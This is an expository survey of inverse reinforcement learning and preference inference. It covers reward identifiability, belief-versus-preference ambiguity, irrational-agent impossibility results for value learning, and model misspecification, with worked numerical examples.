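Accounting for delay keeps the researcher from mistaking urgency for confidence. It also lets the researcher observe another kind of choice, between two equally informative tests, one cheaper but riskier than the other. If the risk is the same for every disease, this choice depends on c, d and b but not on the doctor's confidence, so it shows how much the doctor fears delay. But doubt and concern about error still appear only as a product, so the usual ambiguity between them remains.

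Jarrett and van der Schaar avoid this by calculating the doctor's beliefs instead of inferring them. They treat the frequency of each disease and the accuracy of each test as known, and update the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Waiting then changes beliefs even when no test result arrives. If two diseases are equally likely at first, and one causes complications at 20 percent of steps and the other at 5 percent, five steps without complications lower the probability of the first disease from 50 to 30 percent. A doctor who changes their mind after waiting may therefore be responding sensibly to the absence of complications.

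In one simulation by Jarrett and van der Schaar, the doctor cared three times as much about one type of error as about the other, and the most probable estimates from 300 cases matched the true weights. In another, they deliberately assumed an optimal planner, although the simulated doctor looked only one test ahead and used different stopping thresholds for two diseases. The difference in thresholds then appeared as a difference in how much the doctor minded each error. Jarrett and van der Schaar present the result as a description of what the doctor effectively prioritizes, which may be enough for an audit. But it is unsafe for prediction, because a doctor who looks one step ahead and one who plans optimally may react differently when a new test becomes available.

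### Optimism that looks like carelessness

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) allows the doctor's beliefs to be biased. The researcher chooses which parameters to fix and which to infer. The paper's examples fix the utilities and infer the biases, whereas researchers more commonly assume correct beliefs and infer the rewards.

One of these biases is optimism. The agent considers several possible versions of the world and gives extra weight to those in which it would do well:

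$$\text{weight of a version} \propto \text{unbiased probability} \times \exp(\text{value}/\beta)$$

Here β, which is unrelated to the earlier parameters of that name, controls how the agent's preferences influence its beliefs. A small positive β makes the agent optimistic, a small negative one makes it pessimistic, and a large value of either sign leaves it nearly neutral. Suppose a test is equally likely to be 70 or 80 percent accurate, and the higher accuracy would be worth one more unit to the agent. With β = 1.25, the agent assigns a 69 percent probability to the test being 80 percent accurate, but with β = 1,000 that probability stays at almost exactly 50 percent.

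Jarrett and colleagues show why this matters with two biased simulated doctors who use a test that is 70 percent accurate. A neutral doctor declares a patient ill after three positive results in a row. Both biased doctors do so after about two, but for different reasons. The first is optimistic and overreacts to the results, while the second evaluates them correctly but is content with less evidence.

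Jarrett and colleagues then applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the doctors' beliefs are correct. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. The estimated ratio was 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Both doctors therefore appeared to care too little about mistakes, and the estimates did not distinguish them. When Jarrett and colleagues instead fixed the utilities at their true values and estimated the biases, they could tell the two doctors apart.

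Such evidence could come from cases in which doctors need many test results before they are confident enough to stop. Suppose a test is 70 percent accurate. One doctor believes it is 80 percent accurate and always stops testing at 94 percent confidence, while a second knows the true accuracy and always stops at 84 percent. If half of all patients are ill, both stop after two positive results. If only one patient in a hundred is ill and both doctors know it, the first needs six positive results in a row and the second needs eight. Each result counts for more with the first doctor, who overestimates the test's accuracy, and this difference adds up when many results are needed.

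Jarrett and colleagues also analyzed real records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided every six months whether to order an MRI scan. The estimate of β was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for those over 75. They conclude that clinicians are much less optimistic about the higher-risk groups, and least optimistic about patients over 75.

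The last three numbers differ less than they seem to. If one version of the world is better by one unit, a β of 3.86 raises its odds by 30 percent, while the other three values raise them by less than 0.2 percent, which makes those clinicians practically neutral. The contrast with the overall figure holds within the model, but the model assumes that a scan costs 1 and near-certainty is worth 2.5 for every patient. If clinicians think certainty matters more for older patients, the model has no parameter for this, and the extra scans would appear in the fit as something else, such as a change in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues call their parameters an "as-if" interpretation and do not claim to describe what happens in a clinician's head.

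### When nobody looks

These methods have much less evidence to use if the subject can't look before choosing. If the student has to order lunch by phone from a truck he can't see, and loses his money if the truck isn't there, his order reveals only the product of belief and desire, as with the husbands who bet on an operation. If he could instead see both parking spots from his office, his choices would show what he likes but not what he expects, because he would never have to act on an expectation.

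A person who could look but doesn't is also hard to interpret. Suppose the far spot is again two minutes away in each direction. A student who gives the Mexican truck a 10 percent chance, and would walk 12 extra minutes for it, looks 7 percent of the time. A student who gives it an even chance, but would walk only 0.8 extra minutes, looks just as often. Lengthening the way back would separate them in principle, but both would then look so rarely that the researcher would need hundreds of days to notice the difference. Parking the Mexican truck next to the Korean one and seeing which the student chooses would be quicker.

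## Rewards inferred from a fully known policy: what inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot identify

The food-truck student who never looks behind the building is hard to interpret because his behavior provides so little evidence. Suppose instead that a researcher has watched an agent long enough to know its policy exactly, meaning the probability of every action in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the agent's rewards from this policy. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that their mathematics is almost the same.

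A researcher who knows the policy can already predict what the agent will do if nothing changes, but the rewards matter for predicting what it will do in new circumstances. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate much, so its records can't show directly what a lower tax would do. As Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other rates.

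### Counting the unknowns

Take an agent with 10 states and 3 actions. In each state the policy consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two of them are free, and the whole policy supplies 20 numbers. The agent has 30 rewards, one for each action in each state. Its transition model has 270 free probabilities, because each of the 30 combinations of state and action comes with ten probabilities that add up to one. The researcher therefore has 20 numbers from which to work out 300, plus the discount factor if that is unknown too. (The formula in Rawat and Rust gives 321 unknowns, apparently because it counts all ten probabilities each time and leaves out one reward per state.)

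Economists usually remove the 270 unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations. If the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, the researcher can estimate them from records of what followed each action. That still leaves 30 rewards to infer from 20 numbers, which is one number too few per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy does leave one number per state undetermined. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

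### Why known beliefs are not enough

Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), the softmax rule with a precision of 1. As before, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the states that may follow, discounted by δ. The log-odds of two actions in a state equal the difference between their Qs, so the policy determines these differences but not the Qs themselves.

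Now let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s)$$

This charges the agent h for the state it is in and pays it the discounted h of the state it expects to reach. The value of each state falls by exactly h(s), so the new Q is

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - h(s') \mid s,a] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

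Since h(s) is the same for every action in a state, the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping. In Wei and colleagues' example, in the section on drivers, a change in reward offset a false belief. Here the agent's beliefs are correct throughout, and a change in immediate rewards is offset by a change in later ones.

Consider an agent that is always in one of two states, A or B. In each it can stay or switch to the other. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent earns 1 each time it stays in B and nothing otherwise. If we set h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 5, the rewards become:

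| State and action | True reward | Calculation | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 | 0.5 |
| B, switch | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −5 |

With either reward function, the best plan is to go to B and stay there. At a precision of 1, the agent leaves A 67 percent of the time and stays in B 84 percent of the time, again with either function.

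Then switching out of A stops working, and the agent knows it. An agent with the true reward should stay in B, because it could never return after leaving. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and leaving is worth 0. But the inferred reward still gives 4.5 for every attempt to switch out of A. That 4.5 stood in for the value of reaching B, and the agent now gets it even though the attempts fail. Trying forever is worth 45, so leaving B is worth 0.9 × 45 − 5 = 35.5, compared with 5 for staying, and the agent leaves.

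There is an even simpler reward function that fits any policy perfectly, namely the log-probability of each action. It makes every state equally valuable, so the agent has no reason to care where it goes next, and it will behave in the same way however the transitions change. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this sense. The three functions agree until the switch fails:

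| Reward function | Stays in B while both switches work | Stays in B once the switch out of A fails |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84% | 98% |
| Inferred, with h(B) = 5 | 84% | 5% |
| Log-probability of each action | 84% | 84% |

The inferred function would have made the right prediction if the researcher had recorded the 4.5 as a reward for arriving in B instead of for trying to get there. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this by learning the reward and the shaping function separately. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. With the reward learned this way, the ant could learn to crawl, whereas a method that didn't separate the reward from the shaping function failed completely. However, the method's guarantee covers only deterministic environments in which rewards depend on the state alone.

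### Assumptions that settle the rewards

Economists often fill in the missing number for each state by assuming they know the reward for one action there. In the example, if the researcher knows that switching earns nothing in either state, then h must be 0 and they recover the true reward. But if they wrongly assume instead that staying earns nothing in either state, they will conclude that switching out of A earns 9 and switching out of B earns −10. This reward fits the policy as well as the true one, and again predicts that the agent will leave B after the switch fails.

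So the assumption needs a good reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), a study of people reading serialized fiction. Readers can quit after any episode, and the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. This is plausible, since a story gives nothing to people who have stopped reading it. But the reward for quitting also includes the value of whatever readers do instead. If they have better things to do at some points in the story than at others, the estimates will make it look as if they enjoy the episodes at those points less.

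A researcher can also assume that rewards depend only on the state. Active inference makes a similar assumption when C covers states or observations but not the actions that lead to them. In the example, the assumption rules out h(B) = 5, which would make staying in A and switching out of it earn different amounts. A single policy can determine a state-only reward up to an added constant, provided that the actions differ enough in where they lead. Another advantage is that the data can contradict the assumption. No state-only reward reproduces the policy of the agent in the example, whose true reward is higher for staying in B than for leaving.

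### Watching the agent in more than one environment

A researcher can also change the environment and see what the agent does, instead of assuming part of the answer. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside the differences between reward functions that no experiment could reveal. Their agents always take the best action, so adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward never changes behavior. With the softmax rule and a known precision, doubling does change behavior, because the agent chooses more consistently when the differences in reward are larger. The remaining ambiguity comes from having done too few experiments.

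In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The researcher can find out by moving the walls. One new maze shows that the agent values y, and another shows that it prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

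If the researcher can set the transitions freely, a simple procedure measures every reward:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose which state of each pair to remain in. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds until it is indifferent.

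One experiment can test many states at once, and each round halves either the number of candidates or the range of possible odds. Measuring 100 states to within 1 percent of the range should therefore take about 21 experiments.

The gambles work only if the agent knows the odds. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from the worst state (0) to the best (1), but the agent treats a 75 percent chance as if it were 60 percent. The agent will be indifferent between that state and the gamble when the real chance of getting the best state is 75 percent, so the researcher will record a value of 0.75.

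Few researchers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many analyses misestimated the reward of some square by more than 5. They report that choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective.

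### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues work out when two environments suffice for agents that follow the softmax rule. A false reward function can fit both policies only if it is a shaped version of the true one in both environments, though the shaping functions may differ. Let the environments have discount factors δ and δ̃ and transition probabilities P and P̃. They are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

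$$w(s) - \delta\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\delta\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

can hold only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. In that case the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward function fits them both.

The working and broken versions of the switch meet this condition. For staying in A, the equation becomes 0.1w(A) = 0.1w̃(A), so the two functions agree there. For trying to switch out of A, it becomes w(A) − 0.9w(B) = 0.1w̃(A), because the broken switch leaves the agent in A. The two equations give w(A) = w(B), so w is constant. A researcher who watched the agent before and after the failure could recover its reward, as long as the agent knew about the failure.

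The environments also have to differ enough for the estimates to be accurate in practice. If the switch out of A merely became 99 percent reliable, the condition would still hold, but the agent would stay in B 84.4 percent of the time under the true reward and 84.0 percent under the inferred one. The researcher would need tens of thousands of visits to B to tell the two rewards apart.

Observing two agents with the same rewards and different discount factors can also be enough, since the less patient one gives less weight to the future. A deadline can help in a similar way. If nothing further depends on where the agent ends up, its choice on the last step depends only on immediate rewards. In A, an agent with the true reward will then choose at random, whereas one with the inferred reward will try to switch 99 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which a finite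 horizon reveals the reward. The researcher must know what the final state is worth to the agent, and the agent must know when the end will come.

### Predictions that survive

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition for two environments into a test that a computer can run. The test is to build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors and check that its rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In each of 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, two experts with the same rewards were enough to meet the condition.

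They also found that no number of experts is enough if the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather. A farmer's choices may depend on whether it is raining, but they can't affect the rain, so an extra reward for every rainy day would never change what the farmer does. For the same reason, Mr. Smith's bets could not show how much he wanted his wife to live.

We don't need to know whether the farmer likes rain to predict what they will do in new circumstances, provided they can't affect the weather there either. More generally, a prediction is safe if it follows from every reward function that fits the observations. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this. If watching an expert in the new environment would tell us nothing more about the rewards, any reward function that fits the old observations will also predict behavior in the new environment.

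They tried this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward is not identifiable, and the one they recovered from four experts was wrong. It still led to the right policy when they changed how often the wind blew in each direction. Their second example was a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Observing firms in two environments did not determine the reward, but it was enough to predict investment in a third, where the random shocks had a standard deviation 15 times that of the more volatile of the first two. When they also assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the weights became fully identifiable.

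Predictions also remain correct if only the rewards change, by a known amount. Suppose the agent in the two-state example now receives an extra reward of 2 each time it stays in A. Under the true rewards, moving to A for good is now worth 18, compared with 10 for remaining in B. Under the inferred rewards, the values are 13 and 5. The difference is 8 in both cases, so both correctly predict that the agent will move. The predictions differed when the switch failed because that changed the transitions, and the inferred rewards had the value of future states built into them. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that important classes of economic predictions are robust to this ambiguity, though others are not.

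### An agent that has not noticed the change

All these results assume that the researcher knows what the agent believes in each environment. Knowing how the environment really works isn't enough.

Suppose that the switch out of A fails but the agent hasn't noticed. It will behave exactly as before, trying to switch out of A 67 percent of the time and staying in B 84 percent of the time. A researcher who thinks the agent knows about the failure will then see the same policy in two environments that satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition. Apart from an added constant, only one reward function fits both, the log-probability of each action, because it is the one that makes the agent behave the same way in both. With a constant added to make staying in A worth zero, the result is:

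| State and action | True reward | Reward the researcher infers |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 0 | 0.69 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.92 |
| B, switch | 0 | −0.76 |

The researcher will conclude that the agent likes trying the switch in A for its own sake. The inferred reward function is unique and fits both policies perfectly, so the researcher has no sign of the mistake. In many other cases, a wrong assumption about beliefs leaves no reward function that fits both policies, and the researcher can tell that something is wrong.

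Letting the agent try the broken switch for a while before recording its choices would help. This is reasonable for a mouse that will run the same maze a hundred times, but less so for a rare event like a failed operation or a sudden change in car tax. With several experts, the researcher also has to know that each one understands their own environment and that they all want the same things.

Some newer methods use the recorded transitions directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume the agent has rational expectations, because they evaluate its choices by what happened next instead of by what it expected.

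### Asking people what they expect

If the subjects are human, researchers can ask them what they believe. The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming what they expect.

An answer would show, for example, whether the commuter who takes a back road every morning expects it to get him to work early or enjoys the drive. But any error in his answer would also affect the estimated reward. Arriving early is worth 10 to him and the discount factor is 0.9, so for every ten percentage points by which he overstates his belief that he will arrive early, the estimated value of the drive falls by 0.9.

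Such errors are likely. People round their answers, and someone who has never thought about a probability may make one up that has little to do with how they act. Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to think harder, but it also turns the question into a bet. If they have a stake in the outcome, that bet fails for the same reason as Mr. Smith's. A full transition model would also require too many questions, so researchers have to decide which beliefs matter most. Even perfect answers would supply only the 270 transition probabilities in the earlier count, and the researcher would still lack one number per state.

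Still, an imperfect answer can reveal a large mistake. In the example of the unnoticed failure, we would only need to ask the agent how likely it is to reach B if it tries to switch.

### Tennis players who want to win

Researchers can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs, but only when it is fairly clear what people want. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that professional players want to win. They set the reward for winning a service game (the run of points in which one player serves) to 1 and for losing it to 0.

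The server chooses to aim to the receiver's left, right or body. The state includes the score, whether the serve is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves, because repeating a direction may affect how well the players perform. In each state, the server's choice depends on beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does. The researchers estimate these beliefs from the serve directions, using a softmax rule. They estimate the real probabilities separately, using the outcomes of the serves.

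They find that most of the top players could win more often by choosing different directions. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the researchers calculate that the best strategy would raise this to 91.5 percent. The gain is so large partly because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 will win 62.3 percent of games. The calculation also assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, so they don't recommend the strategy.

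Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost games mainly to the servers' false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses. They estimate that the servers respond almost optimally to these beliefs. A researcher who had assumed rational expectations would have had to explain the same serves by something other than a desire to win.

Fixing the reward alone doesn't determine the beliefs. Each state involves six beliefs (two probabilities for each of three directions), while the frequencies with which the server chooses each direction give only two free numbers. Some beliefs are also hard to separate. On a second serve, where a miss loses the point, a server who expects the ball to land in half the time and to win 80 percent of those points behaves like one who expects it to land in 80 percent of the time and to win half of those points, because the chance of winning is 40 percent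 either way. First serves help separate these beliefs, because a miss there only leads to a second serve. If the server expects to win half of the points that go to a second serve, the first set of beliefs gives a 65 percent chance of winning the point and the second only 50 percent. The researchers deal with the remaining ambiguity by describing the probabilities with a formula that has relatively few parameters.

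Any preference the model leaves out will now appear as a belief. Suppose that serving to the left strains a player's shoulder, and that he would accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of winning the point to avoid it. The model will then represent him as underestimating his chance of winning with that serve by five percentage points. This is the reverse of the mistake in the broken switch example, where a false belief looked like a preference.

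The assumption about what servers want is also open to question. Anderson and colleagues compare three kinds of server, who try to win the whole game, the current point or just the current serve. The model in which they try to win the game is the most faithful to the assumed reward, but it is nearly always rejected because it requires servers to be too pessimistic about their chances. The model in which they think only about the current point usually fits best. The estimated beliefs therefore depend on how far ahead researchers assume players plan, and this problem is even harder if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. A useful check would be to ask players how often they expect each serve to win the point against a given opponent, and compare their answers with the beliefs each model implies.

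## Agents who may be irrational: an impossibility result and its meaning for value learning

The tennis researchers could estimate the servers' beliefs only because they assumed that servers respond sensibly to those beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They are interested in value learning, which aims to build AI systems that work out what people want and help them get it. People forget things, give in to temptation and hold false beliefs, so a system that observes them has to determine which of their actions reflect what they want and which are mistakes.

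A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything between what a person wants and what they do, including skill, beliefs and bad habits. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works, and looks for a planner and a reward function that produce that policy, so that p(R) = π.

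### Five explanations of one commute

Suppose a commuter takes the back road on dry days and the highway on wet ones, although the highway is always quicker. The natural explanation is that he wants to arrive early and overrates the back road in dry weather. The table compares this explanation with four others that fit his behavior equally well. The last column shows what an assistant would do if it accepted each explanation and maximized the corresponding reward.

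| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Arriving early | Picks the road he thinks is quicker, but overrates the back road | Sends him by the highway |
| Reversed | Arriving late | Plans as if he wanted to arrive early, with the same mistake | Sends him by the back road |
| Maximizer | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keeps him to his present routine |
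| Minimizer | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Sends him by the road he avoids |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows his routine whatever the reward | Anything at all |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner is also enough to prove their first theorem, that any reward function fits any policy. Because this planner returns the same policy for every reward, we can pair it with any reward.

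More observations don't help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. More environments, which resolved much of the ambiguity in the previous section, don't help either, because a planner can return whatever the person does in each one.

An assistant that knows nothing about the reward can't rule out a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible. For example, if it has to choose once between two actions worth 1 and −1 but doesn't know which is which, a wrong choice means a loss of 2. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives an average loss of 1.

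### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

The degenerate explanations look contrived, so we might hope to exclude them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be:

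1. Take the shortest program that outputs a pair fitting the behavior, possibly the intended one.
2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add an instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does, and pick the action with the highest reward".

The extra instructions are short, so for every pair (p, R) that fits the policy,

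$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The constant c is an upper bound on how much the extra instructions can add in the chosen programming language. In some languages, c is enormous. For example, the single character "0" might stand for the intended pair while every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which c is intuitively small.

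The same argument applies to the reversed explanation, which puts a minus sign before both the planner and the reward. This changes the complexity by at most c, so we can't rely on simplicity to tell a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

These results prove less than the paper's title suggests. If we use simplicity as a prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so 10 extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable and 100 extra bits about 10³⁰ times. If the intended pair happens to be the simplest, a degenerate pair within c of it could therefore still be far less probable.

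To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the intended pair to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give three arguments. First, human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a good account would have to specify by how much. Second, people disagree about what is rational across cultures, and even one person's view can change when someone rewords the question, so behavior alone doesn't determine one reasonable account. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behavior, despite centuries of trying.

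The conjecture is plausible, but the argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. Picking one out of a thousand acceptable accounts takes only about 10 bits, which may well be less than c. The intended pair would be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones only if it depended on many independent judgments of this kind. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation remains within c bits of the intended one, and which is simpler may depend on the programming language.

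Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs still do well if we also count a program's running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity favors the maximizer and the minimizer.

### A false belief is one kind of bad planning

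The commuter's mistake is a false belief about the back road. In general, an agent that plans perfectly with a wrong transition model is one kind of imperfect planner. If we consider only planners of this kind, the problem is again how to tell beliefs from preferences, as with the agent that had not noticed its switch was broken.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These goals are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with the corresponding belief.

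If Alice's beliefs are the only obstacle to inferring her preferences, we can show her that Bob has a weak hand. She should still call if she wants the money, but fold if she wants him to win. If we allow any planner, this test can't show which she wants, because an Alice who wants Bob to win but acts against her own goal whenever she sees his cards would also call. That explanation is silly, but we reject it because of our assumptions about people, since no observation of Alice rules it out.

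Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The bonus for accurate beliefs in the study of drivers is one example. People often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few simple ones will be enough, and that the rest can be learned from data.

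### Assuming a short list of mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for two mistakes besides random error: false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. An agent that discounts hyperbolically divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (discounted values of 3.44 and 3.23), but on the thirtieth day it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 and 55).

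A sophisticated agent foresees such reversals, while a naive one doesn't. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program uses Bayes' rule to compare how well many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness explain the agent's path. Every agent it models tends to choose what it values, which rules out the reversed explanation from the start.

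The ambiguity between belief and preference remains. An agent that takes the long route may be avoiding donuts, or it may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop on that route is closed. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route without telling them what the agent knew, and both the people and the program gave false belief and ordinary preference more weight than temptation. Telling the agent that the noodle shop is closed would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent avoiding temptation would still take the long route.

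In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café. The program assigned a 59 percent probability to the agent preferring the café, and 54 percent of the people said the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts.

This agreement is weak evidence. The paper reports a 95 percent interval of ±7 percentage points around the 54 percent, but 7 points is only one standard error for 50 independent answers. The interval should be about twice as wide, so the people may have been evenly split. As with the food-truck student, nobody can check whether the human judges were right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards of evaluation.

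### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they tested two further assumptions. One is that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The other is that the person is close to optimal, so a neural network first trained to imitate an optimal planner needs only some adjustment.

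The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One was optimal. The others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. Each also had a version that chose with random noise. The score is the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The averages below come from Shah and colleagues' detailed results:

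| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a noisily rational one | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts as an optimal planner and then adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns planner and reward from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
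| Exact planner, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both kinds of learning beat a fixed assumption on average. But the networks plan only approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation loses more than learning the bias gains. Their results support this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored the biases. When the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner did much worse than the networks that learned.

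Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. For the optimal demonstrator, the network that learned from scratch predicted 72 percent of moves, compared with 64 percent for the one that started as an optimal planner. An observer who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the network that learned from scratch, even though it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this.

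The test was easy in one respect, because an assistant can score well by finding the best square and staying there, and most of the biased demonstrators eventually reached that square. The two false beliefs tested, overconfidence and underconfidence, mainly changed the route. A false belief that sent the demonstrator to the wrong square would harm the assistant's performance more.

### Informative mistakes

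If an observer knows what kind of mistake an agent makes, the mistake can reveal a preference that perfect planning would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an agent can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent stays away, whatever the rewards are worth. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, revealing which one it prefers.

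Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes yes-or-no decisions in which people must trade one kind of error against another. Suppose a doctor thinks failing to treat an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. She should then treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 20 percent. If every patient's chance is either 1 or 99 percent, her decisions show only that the ratio is between 1/99 and 99, but her decisions about patients with chances near 20 percent would reveal the ratio. The paper shows that such uncertain decisions can identify preferences exactly even when the person doesn't decide optimally.

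But this can't be true of every kind of mistake, because a doctor who misjudges the chances can behave exactly like one who weighs the errors differently.

### Models that are slightly wrong

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this problem for the standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data. A researcher who assumes that people choose by the softmax rule can tolerate an error in the precision, because it only rescales the inferred reward. But with even a tiny error in the transition model or the discount factor, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be close to the true one.

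To see why, suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of reaching a certain place. The agent knows this and is indifferent to the action, but the researcher thinks the agent believes the chance is 11 percent. A reward of 890 for reaching the place and −110 for missing it averages zero at 11 percent, so it seems to explain the indifference. At 10 percent, the same reward averages −10, and an assistant relying on it would avoid a harmless action. If the researcher's error were ten times smaller, a reward ten times larger would have the same effect.

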